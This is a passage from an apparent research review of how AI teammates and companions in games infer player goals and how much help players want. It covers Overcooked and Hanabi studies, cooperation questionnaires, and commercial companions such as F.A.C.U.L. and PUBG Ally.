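The predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. They helped with both cooks, including the fictitious co-play cook, which was already the better partner. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit did not come from the arrows alone. In the recordings, the display seemed most useful when the AI could take either of two sensible routes and the player needed to know which one to keep clear.

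The arrows made no difference in *Clear Division*, a large kitchen where one player naturally fills the pots and the other serves. The two rarely cross paths, so Wang and colleagues think there was little left to improve. This is plausible, but every participant played *Clear Division* last. By then, they had played eight rounds with the same two cooks and may have learned to anticipate them without the arrows.

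With human partners, the program correctly predicted 60 to 87 per cent of the cook's actions, depending on the cook and the kitchen. In eight of the ten combinations it was less accurate than with AI partners, probably because people created situations missing from its training recordings.

The display changed people's opinions less than their scores. In the four kitchens where the display helped, people who saw the predictions felt better able to tell what the AI intended. But they were no more satisfied with the AI, which was the same with or without the display, and their ratings of how efficiently they cooperated were not clearly higher than those of people without the display.

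An AI can also announce its intentions in words, but this worked less well in a later experiment. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used an AI cook that first chooses a small task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and then carries it out. The cook announced its current task as text or speech when the information seemed useful. The 38 participants each played four 80-second rounds in *Counter Circuit* with a cook that used text, used speech or stayed silent.

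The average score was 125 with the silent cook and 114 with announcements. The difference was not significant, though the study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. People's feelings about the AI differed more clearly. They rated their bond with the silent cook 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and one person wrote, "I think we became friends." The cook that used text got 4.3, and the one that spoke got only 3.2.

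Fernandes and Sardinha suspect that speech led people to expect the cook to do what it had announced. The cook chose its task again at every time step, so it could announce one task and immediately switch to another. Text was easier to ignore, and one participant noticed it only in the last round. The comments support this explanation, but only ten people heard the spoken version, and a proper test would require a speaking cook that sticks to its announcements.

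The two displays also give the player different information. Wang and colleagues' program learned from what the cook did next, so its predictions could allow for changes of mind. The announcements gave only the cook's choice at that moment. The prediction is more useful to a player trying to stay out of the way.

### Hanabi: similar scores and a clear preference

In the standard two-player version of Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards. Together they try to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or uses a token to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. A perfect score is 25, and the game ends if the players misplay three cards. Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, and a partner who interprets hints differently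 can ruin the game.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two leading programs of the time. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, using a method designed to prevent private codes and make it a good partner for strangers. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

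The study's 29 participants played three games with one program and then three with the other, without being told which was which. The researchers balanced the order across participants. Scores did not differ significantly between the two programs, but when participants compared them directly, they preferred *SmartBot*, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They also felt that it understood them better.

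Even people who did very well with *Other-Play* disliked it. Three participants scored 24 in a game with it, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for *SmartBot*. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with *Other-Play* and 35 with *SmartBot*.

Every question had a clear winner except which partner caused more mental work. Some people found *Other-Play* easy to play with only after they had given up on it, so this result is less favourable to it than it seems. One participant, whose hints it had repeatedly ignored, said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

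The ten less experienced players rated the two programs about equally, while the 19 experienced ones rated *Other-Play* much lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. Experienced players may also have firmer expectations about what a hint means and be more likely to notice when a partner breaks them.

The study tested only one program of each kind, so it can't establish that people generally prefer rule-based partners to learned ones. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, suggests that they don't. Among its 241 players, some learned partners were more popular than rule-based ones. The team's score still only weakly predicted how people rated the teamwork, so the earlier gap between score and preference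 was not unique to *Other-Play*.

### Questionnaires for cooperation

Researchers often write their own survey questions, which makes opinions hard to compare between studies. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires, both answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it made its goals clear, and is based on eight qualities of a good teammate, including reliability and responsiveness to direction. The *Teaming Perception Scale* has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's contribution.

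Attig and colleagues tested the questionnaires in three studies with 409 people in total. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi. In the second, 182 people checked articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 drivers of electric cars used the first questionnaire to rate Tesla's trip planner, which is closer to a tool than a teammate.

The students played two games each with another person, a rule-based program and a learned program. Their average ratings were:

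| Rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The questionnaire scores clearly separated the learned program from the other two partners, as Attig and colleagues had expected when they chose it. The program had learned by playing with the rule-based one, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, had found that most programs trained this way play well only with partners they practised with. The result is good evidence that the questionnaires can detect a poor partner, but not that learned partners are poor in general.

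The gap between the human and the rule-based program is harder to interpret. The students found out whether their partner had been human after playing but before answering, so some of the gap may reflect what they think of AI.

People rated their own contribution almost identically with all three partners, partly because Hanabi forces everyone to cooperate. Attig and colleagues suspect that people also tend to see themselves as good teammates whatever happens. Researchers who want to know how an AI affects a person's effort should probably measure that effort directly.

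The questionnaires measure things that game scores cannot, such as whether a player could follow what the partner was doing or had to compensate for it. However, ratings of cooperativity correlated strongly with ratings of competence, at 0.74 on average, so the cooperativity ratings may partly measure whether people thought the partner was good at the task. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with actual performance.

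They also dropped one statement from the first questionnaire, about whether the partner realized that the two players had different approaches to reaching the goal. It fitted poorly with the rest, and people were unusually unsure how to answer it. It probably came closest to measuring whether the partner had understood the player correctly. People may find that hard to judge from a couple of games, which would make goal inference difficult to measure by survey.

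### Order, recruitment and short acquaintance

In many of these experiments, each person plays with every partner, which researchers call a *within-subject* design. This allows direct comparison and requires fewer people, but participants improve with practice. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, where each person kept the same type of partner, scores rose by 4.6 to 11.2 points per round, depending on the group. At that rate, a partner who always came fourth would gain 14 to 34 points over one who always came first, which is more than the difference between the silent and announcing cooks. Scores in the 2021 Hanabi study also rose significantly from the first set of games to the second.

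Varying the order of partners, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft, deals with most of this problem. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) varies the order in its *Overcooked* test and hides which method controls the cook. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) randomized the order of partners for its 30 participants but kept the kitchens in a fixed order, which allows fair comparisons between partners but not between kitchens.

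People can still judge each partner against the last one even when researchers vary the order. Giving each person only one kind of partner avoids this but leaves them nothing to compare it with. Wang and colleagues found that people who saw random predictions still tended to rate them 3 or 4 out of 7, apparently because they did not know better ones existed.

The choice of participants can also affect the results. Recruiting online is quick and reaches a wider range of people than recruiting at a university. The 73 players in the Cross-Environment Co-Play test, for example, were aged 19 to 72. But people paid for a short session have less reason to care about an annoying partner than someone who has set aside an evening to play. Players' experience can matter too. If the 2021 Hanabi study had recruited only beginners, it would probably have found little difference in how people felt about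 the two programs.

Most of these partnerships are also brief. *NestRL* (2026), for example, tested its AI cooks with 25 people in sessions of about 15 minutes. Short tests favour a partner that is good immediately over one that improves as the two get used to each other. In the *Overcooked* studies from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs improved from one game to the next while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level, so comparing only their first games would miss this difference. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts the teams in 53 papers into five types, partly by whether they were temporary or long-term, and questions whether findings from one type apply to another.

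Researchers need both scores and ratings because each misses differences that the other reveals. Scores alone did not separate the two Hanabi programs in the 2021 study, and satisfaction ratings alone would have missed that Wang and colleagues' display helped people deliver more soup. Ratings can also mislead, since a player who has given up may report that the game was easy. A simple extra check would be to offer participants an optional final game with a partner of their choice, and record whom they pick and how many stay to play.

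## Experiments on how much help players want

People often play a game because they want to reach a goal themselves. Someone who starts a crossword wants it finished but doesn't want a helper to fill it in. A companion can therefore infer a player's goal perfectly and still give unwanted help.

### A puzzle with four levels of help

Zhang and colleagues tested this with their virtual-reality puzzle, in which the player pushes five coloured stones onto matching circles to open a door. Their 24 participants each played it in four ways, in an order that varied between participants:

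- *Alone*, with no help.
- *With commands*, telling the companion which stone to move and where.
- *With discussion*, where the companion proposed a plan and, once the player agreed, the two carried it out together.
- *Fully automated*, where the companion solved the puzzle while the player watched.

After each version, participants filled in two questionnaires. The NASA-TLX measures workload, including mental and physical demand, effort and frustration. The MiniPXI has eleven questions about the experience of playing, including enjoyment, challenge, autonomy and immersion. In an interview afterwards, participants named their favourite version.

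| Version | Workload (0 to 20) | Player experience (higher is better) | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.23 | 5.47 | 3 |
| With commands | 5.59 | 6.16 | 10 |
| With discussion | 5.06 | 5.89 | 11 |
| Fully automated | 3.69 | 2.61 | 0 |

The version had a significant effect on both workload (F(3, 69) = 20.81, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.475) and experience (F(2.12, 48.82) = 103.70, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.818). Both effects are large, as partial η² measures effect size on a scale from 0 to 1. Full automation led to significantly lower workload and significantly worse experience than every other version. Commands and discussion both reduced workload compared with playing alone, but only commands significantly improved the experience (p = 0.002, against 0.117 for discussion).

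Full automation was bound to score badly on challenge and control, because the player only watches. It is more informative that players enjoyed this version less and that nobody preferred it. Frustration did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.682), so a developer who measured only workload and frustration would have picked full automation as the best design.

The automated companion also did not interact with the player, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the work from the effect of losing the conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest varying the two separately in future studies.

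The companion had the goal and the stones' positions from the start, so the results concern only how to deliver help. The puzzle was also short, and several participants said it was easy enough to solve alone. Discussion might do better in a game where players need advice, or if the companion replied faster than the roughly three to five seconds it took in that version.

### Four types of player

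Zhang and colleagues used the interviews to sort participants into four types according to their gaming habits:

| Type | Players | Preferred alone | Preferred commands | Preferred discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-oriented | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Competitive | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Narrative | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Social | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Task-oriented players cared mostly about finishing. They liked handing over the boring parts, and some found talking with the companion a waste of time. Competitive players wanted a say in strategy, and one who enjoyed giving orders called the companion "a good soldier". Narrative players play for the story, so they enjoyed the conversation and wanted the companion to have a past and facial expressions. The two social players, who usually play only with friends, cared more about quick replies than elaborate ones.

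These types only weakly predict what any one person wants. A companion that knew each person's type and used the most popular version for that type would have given 14 of the 24 people their favourite, compared with 11 if it had used discussion for everyone. The researchers defined the types after the experiment and treat the differences between them as exploratory.

The help a player wants also depends on the task. One narrative player said that the repetitive daily tasks in *Genshin Impact*, an online adventure game, had drained their enthusiasm, and suggested that a companion could do those tasks instead. The same player might be annoyed if the companion solved a puzzle for them.

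### Training teammates to serve the player's own goals

An AI teammate that concentrates on winning can leave a person with little to do. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, worked on this problem in *Honor of Kings*, where two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular answer, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which rates individual performance. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have "highlights", such as killing several opponents in quick succession.

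The researchers turned these four personal goals into a *human reward*, which includes 1 point for a kill and −1 for a death. Adding it to the AI teammates' own reward can give them credit for things they had no part in, because players earn much of the human reward without help. In simulation, teammates trained this way followed the artificial player around for the entire game, and the team won far less often.

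Gao and colleagues therefore rewarded *human gain*, the improvement over what the player would have achieved anyway:

Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s)

Gᴴ is the discounted human reward the player goes on to collect. V₀(s) is how much of it the player could expect to collect from the same situation with the original teammates, which were trained only to win. Suppose V₀(s) is 5 points. If a teammate leaves a monster for the player, who can then expect 8 points, the gain is 8 − 5 = 3. If the teammate just follows the player, who can still expect 5, the gain is 0.

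Training has two stages:

1. The original teammates play with an artificial player, and a neural network learns to estimate V₀.
2. The researchers freeze this estimate and train the teammates further. The training signal for each action is A(s, a) + α[Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s)]. A is how much better than usual the action is for the teammates' original reward, Δ̂ is the average gain from actions that do help, and α is a weight, set to 2. Half of the training takes place in teams without the artificial player, so that the teammates do not forget how to win.

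It is not entirely clear why this works better than adding the human reward directly. V₀ and Δ̂ depend only on the situation, and subtracting such quantities does not, on average, change which actions this sort of training favours. Much of the improvement may come from steadier learning or from filtering out actions that bring no gain, which the paper also describes.

The 30 players then each played 20 matches with either the original or the retrained teammates, without knowing which. Half of the players ranked in the top 1 per cent and half in the top 30 per cent.

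| Average result | Top 1%: original | Top 1%: retrained | Top 30%: original | Top 30%: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won (%) | 52 | 46.7 | 34 | 30 |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

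With the retrained teammates, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than the stronger players did with the original teammates. Both groups won less often with the retrained teammates but enjoyed the matches much more, even though they earned an extra $2 for each win on top of $5 per match.

Helping with personal goals may reduce wins, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If players split their matches evenly between the two sets of teammates, the difference is eight wins in 150 for the stronger group and six in 150 for the weaker one, which could easily be chance. However, the win rate also fell slightly over 10,000 simulated games. Gao and colleagues added a threshold that lets developers adjust the balance between winning and helping. The teammates help with personal goals only when their estimate of the team's prospects is above the threshold, so raising it means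 more wins and less help.

This is good evidence that many players will accept a few more losses in return for a bigger part in the game. The instructions may have somewhat exaggerated this preference, because they told participants that their teammates would help them with their individual goals, which could have encouraged participants to judge the teammates by that. The teammates also pursued the same four goals for everyone instead of working out what each player wanted, so they would have steered a player towards more kills even if that player wanted to practise defending.

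### Credit for success

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Mayer, Song and colleagues looked more closely at how much of the success people want for themselves. In their game, a person and an AI partner catch moving targets worth different numbers of points and try to maximize their combined score. The 287 participants each played with two of five partners and chose between them. One partner ignored the person and would take a target they were already chasing. The other four left that target alone, and three of them had an added rule. One kept to the other half of the arena, one paused between catches and one went for the least valuable targets.

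When targets were scarce, the partner that ignored people produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20 per cent of its comparisons. They chose the partner that went for the least valuable targets 67 per cent of the time. When targets were plentiful, they chose that partner 44 per cent of the time and rated it the least competent, probably because it was now obviously passing up good points. So people want a partner that leaves them something worthwhile to do, as long as it doesn't play badly to do so.

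The gap between the person's score and the AI's score was a useful predictor of these choices, but neither score was useful on its own. People preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

The partner that simply avoided the person's target came close to the best team score when targets were scarce and had the highest when they were plentiful, though that lead was not statistically significant. People chose it 65 and 62 per cent of the time. However, unlike most companions, it received data from the game showing which target the person had clicked.

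### When to speak and when to wait

Good advice can annoy players if it comes at the wrong time. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) gave ten people with computer science degrees an AI helper called PEARL in a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. PEARL commented whenever a participant added a new link to the board, unless they had switched this feature off. At least five participants minimized PEARL or abandoned it. Participants' average frustration was 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with a display of other players' solutions.

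Four participants complained about the interruptions, though several of them liked PEARL's explanations when they had asked for them. One pointed out that PEARL gave feedback on every change, "even though you haven't finished your updates". A helper that comments immediately has not seen enough to tell whether a single link is a mistake or part of a good plan.

Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tried letting people choose when an AI would help. Their 66 participants solved puzzles in which they slid cars out of the way to free a red one. One group had no help, one could press a button to have the AI make some moves, and one chose in advance how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second and 5 cents per AI move.

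All three groups made similar progress. People rated the timer's help 5.0 out of 7 and the button's 4.1, but the difference was significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got (p = 0.028 and 0.039). This is fairly weak evidence that the timer was better, because the way people get help can affect how much of it they use. But the ratings show that people can accept unrequested help, at least when they have set the terms and it arrives while they are stuck.

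In the group without help, ten of the 12 people who had planned their moves said they would have preferred to ask for help, while five of the nine who had used trial and error would have preferred help after failed attempts. Most wanted only a small nudge, and they thought they should control over 80 per cent of the moves.

Players who are learning a game may also refuse help because it can remove their reason to learn. In *Support Autonomy*, Choong, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a new strategy game with and without an AI suggestion every turn. The players wanted to avoid losing that reason, and they wanted to decide when and how they got guidance.

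Developers can also train a model to decide when to speak and for how long. *Proact-VL* (2026) does this for companions that watch game video, and reports better timing than existing methods. Its applications include commentary, though, and a moment that suits a comment on a fight may not suit advice on how to win it.

### Inferring how much help a player wants

In an assistance game, the hidden reward has to include everything the player cares about. Many players want a suitable challenge, control over what happens and a chance to learn, as well as a finished house or an open door. The wishes for challenge, control and learning are harder to infer than the player's next task, because a player who wants to solve the puzzle and a player who just wants the door open may both start by walking to the same red stone.

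In an invented example, a companion is certain that the player wants the red stone on the red circle, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the player wants help moving it. Moving the stone gains 1 point if the player wants help and loses 2 if not, so on average it loses half a point. The companion can't learn whether the player wants help by watching them walk to the stone, because players who want help and players who don't both do that.

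The companion could move the stone and watch the reaction. Suppose a player who wanted to move it themselves pushes it back 30 per cent of the time, and a player who wanted help does so 2 per cent of the time. If the player pushes it back, the probability that they want help drops to 6 per cent. If they do nothing, it rises only to 58 per cent, because most players who didn't want help put up with it. Helping would then still lose a quarter of a point on average.

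A companion that preserves a player's empowerment would protect some of their control, but it could not tell an enjoyable puzzle from a chore. *Creating an Adaptive Collaborative Playstyle-Aware Companion Agent* (Arendse, 2023) instead describes a program that tries to infer the player's style. It updates its estimate with Bayes' rule after every step, then selects the companion behaviour that worked best with that style in earlier simulations. The program recognized styles in recordings of real people playing *Super Mario Bros.*, and in a dungeon game it earned a higher joint reward than companions that did not adapt. But the players in the dungeon game were artificial, with a fixed reward for each style, so the result does not show that real players would enjoy the help more.

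Researchers could get better evidence from several measurements:

- **Pauses.** Luo and colleagues found that the typical pause before a request for help was longer than about 92 per cent of that player's other pauses in the same puzzle. Their participants were paying for every second, however. In an ordinary game, a long pause may just mean that the player is admiring the view.
- **Reactions to help.** A game can record when players undo the companion's work, interrupt it or switch it off.
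- **Choices between kinds of help.** Players could choose between a hint, the next move and the full solution, in chores as well as puzzles. Someone who takes the full solution for chores and only hints for puzzles has revealed something that their ordinary moves would not.
- **Separate questions about challenge and control.** The MiniPXI already asks about these.
- **Performance without the companion.** A later test alone would show whether the player had learned anything. Li and colleagues gave a knowledge test only once, after participants had used both tools, so it could not show which tool had taught them more.

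A companion could also ask players how much help they want, but it would have to keep asking. One PEARL user said they might need a full explanation when they were far from a solution, but that day they had been close and "just needed a hint".

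## Companions released or tested in commercial games

A companion can ask players how much help they want only if it understands their answers. Game companies have worked mostly on getting companions to understand what players say, and the companions they have shown since 2025 mainly take spoken orders. Their published results give much more evidence about whether a companion follows orders than about whether it can work out what a silent player is trying to do.

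### How F.A.C.U.L. carries out an order

The best-documented example is F.A.C.U.L., which the Chinese company Tencent built for *Arena Breakout: Infinite*, a shooter in which players collect equipment and try to escape with it. Players of such games usually command their allies with hotkeys or a wheel of fixed orders like "attack" and "retreat". A wheel has no way to specify which tree to hide behind, so F.A.C.U.L. lets the player say it aloud. As *F.A.C.U.L.* explains, the system works in five steps:

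1. A speech recognition program turns the player's voice into text.
2. A small model with 104 million parameters splits the text into separate orders and labels each with an intention, from 25 categories, and a target. In "Hold position at the red door, I will grab the loot", it has to recognize that the door is for the companion and the loot is for the player.
3. If the small model is not confident enough, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters takes over. It writes a few lines of Python code that call ready-made functions such as "move" or "attack".
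4. Another program finds the target in the game. It compares the player's words with the labels of nearby objects and, if that is not enough, with pictures of them. It then ranks the candidates by their distance and direction from the player.
5. A *behaviour tree*, which is a hand-written chart of conditions and actions, carries out the order, and a speech program reads out a reply.

Step 4 can handle nested descriptions. If the player asks for a cardboard box behind the red sofa on the first floor of the motel, the program finds the floor, then the sofa, then the box.

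Step 3 depends on the small model being unsure at the right times. Programs that sort text into categories are often confident even when nothing on their list fits. The developers therefore trained the model on two sorts of command, those it should handle and those it should pass on. Leaving out a constant, the training minimizes

L = E − λH, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, summing over categories j

E is the model's error on the commands it should handle, with rare categories counting for more. H is the *entropy* of its prediction, averaged over the commands it should pass on, and λ sets the weight of H. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. If the model has to choose between throwing a grenade, smoke, food or water, the entropy is 0 when it is certain of one and log 4, or 1.39, when it gives each a probability of 25 per cent. Training rewards the model for an even spread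 when a command does not fit, so its confidence is low and the command goes to the language model.

### What the 87.2 per cent measures

The developers tested the system on 2,550 commands from 100 game sessions. Players gave a thumbs-up when the companion did what they wanted and a thumbs-down when it did not. At least two experienced players then reviewed each failure and wrote down the correct action. The results for interpreting the commands, before matching them to objects, were:

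| Method | Correct (%) | Commands sent to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 74.9 | 0 |
| Small model without the entropy training, plus language model | 83.1 | 229 |
| Small model with the entropy training, plus language model | 88.6 | 402 |
| Language model alone | 90.8 | 2,550 |

The entropy training clearly helped the small model choose which commands to pass on. But the model got about 640 commands wrong when it worked alone, and it passed on only 402. It must have kept at least about 240 that it had misread, more than a tenth of those it handled itself. These mistakes are awkward for the player because the companion confidently sets off to do the wrong thing.

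The complete system, including the search for objects, got 87.2 per cent of commands right and took about 613 milliseconds to respond. Sessions averaged about 25 commands, so a player could expect roughly three mistakes in each. The small model saved computing power, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of players. The full system could process 916 commands per second, compared with 210 on the same hardware for a version that used the language model for everything. This matches the 77 per cent cut in running costs that the developers report. Players did not get faster responses, since the version without the small model took 614 milliseconds. That version was also slightly more accurate, at 89.2 per cent.

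How the developers collected answers may also favour F.A.C.U.L. over the other programs in the comparison. When a player approved an action, the developers stored it as the correct answer. If another program chose a different action that the player would have liked just as much, the test would have counted it as wrong.

### Orders, hints and unspoken goals

F.A.C.U.L. can respond to some indirect requests. When a player says "I'm thirsty", the companion brings water, and when a player remarks that something is wrong with a door, it goes to check. In both cases the companion has to infer the request, but the player has almost stated it.

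Unlike the Minecraft assistant, the system has no step that estimates the player's goal from their actions. An *Arena Breakout* player who wants to sneak around a building instead of fighting has to say so.

Some orders fail even when the player states them clearly. The companion had to refuse to count down from a number because nobody had written that action into its behaviour tree. It also struggled with "Go to the richest building", which requires knowing how players talk about the map, and with "the second window from the left on the second floor", which requires better spatial reasoning than its picture-matching program can do. The developers expect more testing with players to improve how it handles slang. The missing actions are a more basic limit because someone has to write each one.

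The developers also asked 24 regular players to compare F.A.C.U.L. with random human teammates, a command wheel and playing alone. Players most often chose F.A.C.U.L. and human teammates for enjoyment and for help with winning. They preferred F.A.C.U.L. for interaction, for following commands and, by a wide margin, for casual play. The command wheel came last on most questions.

The developers chose people who played often and had already used F.A.C.U.L., so that they would know all four options. This probably made the results more favourable. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion and 300 keep using it. If 80 per cent of those 300 like it and 20 per cent of the other 700 do, a survey of regular users will show 80 per cent approval, although only 38 per cent of everyone who tried it likes it. The study is decent evidence that people who already use the companion like it better than a command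 wheel. It can't show how many new players would like it, and its questions about winning measured players' opinions rather than match results.

*F.A.C.U.L.* describes a rival companion in *Naraka: Bladepoint*, a fighting game from the Chinese company NetEase, as good at conversation but unable to understand the state of the game or find relevant objects. This may be accurate, but 12 of the 15 people who wrote the paper worked at Tencent, a competitor of NetEase, and they did not test the two companions side by side.

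### PUBG Ally: a teammate on the player's own computer

The South Korean company Krafton made a talking companion available to a much wider public in *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, a shooter in which the last player or team alive wins. From 17 June to 1 July 2026, players could enter a special mode, Ally Duo, with an AI teammate called Ella, which runs on Krafton's PUBG Ally technology.

NVIDIA (2026), the chipmaker that supplied much of the software, published an interview with two of the people who built Ally. Like F.A.C.U.L., Ally combines a behaviour tree with a language model. The behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and reactions to attacks, which cannot wait for a language model to finish. The language model interprets what the player wants, chooses what Ally says and can request actions from the behaviour tree.

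The two companions differ in what activates them. Ally's language model runs when the player speaks and also when something happens in the match. It can then request short descriptions of its own condition, its teammate, nearby items or the fighting. One description, for example, lists an M416 rifle with 24 of 30 bullets left. The developers trained the model to request new descriptions instead of relying on earlier ones, because information about a gunfight goes out of date in seconds.

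The whole system runs on the player's graphics card. Krafton had tried larger models on remote servers, but the replies were too slow. NVIDIA had earlier announced plans for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the released version has 2 billion and must share the card's memory with the game. To make up for the small model's limits, the developers restricted it to a single map and a fixed list of items. They also trained it on the answers of a larger model that had a detailed description of the game.

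According to NVIDIA, Ally decides when to loot, fight and move in support of the player, without constant prompting. This is more initiative than F.A.C.U.L. shows, but it need not involve any inference about the player. Both teammates have the goal of surviving, and a program can pursue that goal without modeling what this particular person enjoys.

Ally comes closer to learning what a player wants through its memory. Krafton has shown a version that stores the player's name, favourite weapons and usual landing places, along with notable moments from earlier matches. In playtests, one player asked it to look out for a Beryl, a type of rifle, and in later matches it looked for one without being asked. This is useful, but Ally is reusing an earlier request, which helps only while the player still wants the same thing. A player who now prefers sniper rifles would have to tell it.

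### What Krafton has disclosed

Krafton's developers compared versions of Ally in live playtests, used surveys and written comments to find out what people noticed, and refined the chosen models with feedback from over a thousand players, far more than in any of the laboratory studies of assistants. But the interview includes no scores, failure rates or comparison with playing alone, and the company selected the comments used as examples of memory.

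The company's other statements are about as general. *Krafton: "Users Dislike AI Bots That Are Too Good"* (Gwak, 2026) reports that the head of the company's game AI research said at a July seminar that players dislike bots that play too well. So the team was testing a range of skill levels, from a companion that just fills an empty place to one as good as a person. It wanted to make a partner people would want to play with. This fits what Ellie's developers found when she killed too many enemies, and what Gao and colleagues found in *Honor of Kings*. But it adds little evidence, because Gwak's article contains no data and the remark could also apply to bots on the opposing side.

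Two weeks later, the chief executive told investors that players had responded well to Ally's quality and to how much fun it was. *Krafton: "PUBG Ally Received Positive Reactions"* (Moon, 2026) also reports that an upgraded version was in development and that the company was considering whether it could make money from it. The article gives no figures for how many people played, how long they stayed or how many came back. Once Krafton charges for a companion, it will have a financial reason to care more about those numbers than about whether the help was any good.

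Krafton promised to give more detail at the AI and Games Conference on 10 November. The advance description of the talk lists the system's design, lessons from testing with real players and insights from the live release, but includes no results. Krafton held another call with investors on the same day. *Krafton: "700 Billion Won Is the Minimum Share Buyback"* (Gwak, 2026) describes plans to sell language models outside games and does not mention Ally. The company had not dropped the general idea, since a few days earlier it had announced an AI system meant to help robots understand people (Krafton, 2026).

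### What people outside the company saw

Independent accounts of Ally are few and not very good. The most specific is *PUBG Ally Duo*, a guide on AllThings.How without a named author. It describes Ella marking an enemy through trees more than 200 metres away, then saying there are no enemies in sight when several are clearly visible. Ella also says a supply package is gone when it is still there, and doesn't fire while an enemy shoots at point-blank range.

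These failures matter even though the source is weak, because the developers had tried to prevent them by training the model to check the game before making factual claims. The model may have failed to check, or the description it received may have left out enemies that a person could see. The guide does not include enough detail to determine which happened, or how often such mistakes occurred.

TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs* (2026) also criticized Ella, calling her artificial and "borderline sycophantic", and reported that more players on Reddit were baffled or scathing than curious. Several complaints were about how much the companion talked, which in a shooter can cover the sound of footsteps. But the writer had only watched a demonstration video, on the day the mode opened, and many of the commenters had probably not played it either. Krafton's report of positive reactions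 and this report of negative ones could both be accurate, since the people who choose to play with an AI teammate are not the same people who complain about the idea online.

Some players may also have wanted something other than competent help. Moon (2026), in *Krafton to Introduce First AI Character in "Battlegrounds"*, quotes the game's head of development, who expected video creators to use Ally to stage amusing situations. A companion that ignores an attacker at point-blank range might suit such videos well.

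Company can matter more than competence outside shooter videos too. In 404 Media's *I Replaced My Friends With AI Because They Won't Play Tarkov*, a reporter used a separate AI service for company while playing *Escape from Tarkov*, a notoriously difficult shooter. The reporter enjoyed it despite the usual faults of chatbots, and found that frightening. One person's experience proves very little, but it is a good reason not to assume that a companion helped players play just because they liked it.

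### Ubisoft's Teammates

In November 2025, the French company Ubisoft showed *Teammates*, a short prototype shooter in which the player talks to two allies, Sofia and Pablo, and to Jaspar, an assistant with no body in the game. The allies shoot, take cover and follow the player according to hand-written rules, and a language model handles what the rules don't cover, such as the player's latest request. Jaspar relies entirely on the language model.

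GamesBeat's *Ubisoft's 'Teammates' demo showcases the future of AI NPCs* (2025) describes a session of over an hour. The allies carried out orders such as flanking an enemy, but refused orders that would have put them in danger. They never repeated a line or an action. The prototype used Google's Gemini 2 model, and some replies took a couple of seconds, which one attendee blamed on busy Google servers.

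When the reporter asked how to heal, Jaspar gave directions to health packs, although the game had no health packs or healing. The characters also had information about an object only if a developer had written a description of it, so Jaspar could not read graffiti on a wall. A companion that infers goals would have the same problem, because it could not work out why a player keeps stopping to look at graffiti it has no record of.

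Ubisoft paid for the reporter's travel and hotel, though the article describes the faults fairly frankly. Ubisoft never intended to release the prototype, but it let a selected group of players try it and comment, and says its other studios are eager to use the results. GamesBeat reports no measurements of how often the allies understood an order or whether they helped anyone win.

### Laboratory and commercial systems compared

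The table sets these three companions beside four research systems from earlier sections.

| System | What it observes | How it gets the player's goal | Who measured success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in *Collaborative Ghostbuster* | Positions and moves | Infers which ghost the player is after | Its designers, with 20 students | Largest level took 4.3% longer than with a human expert |
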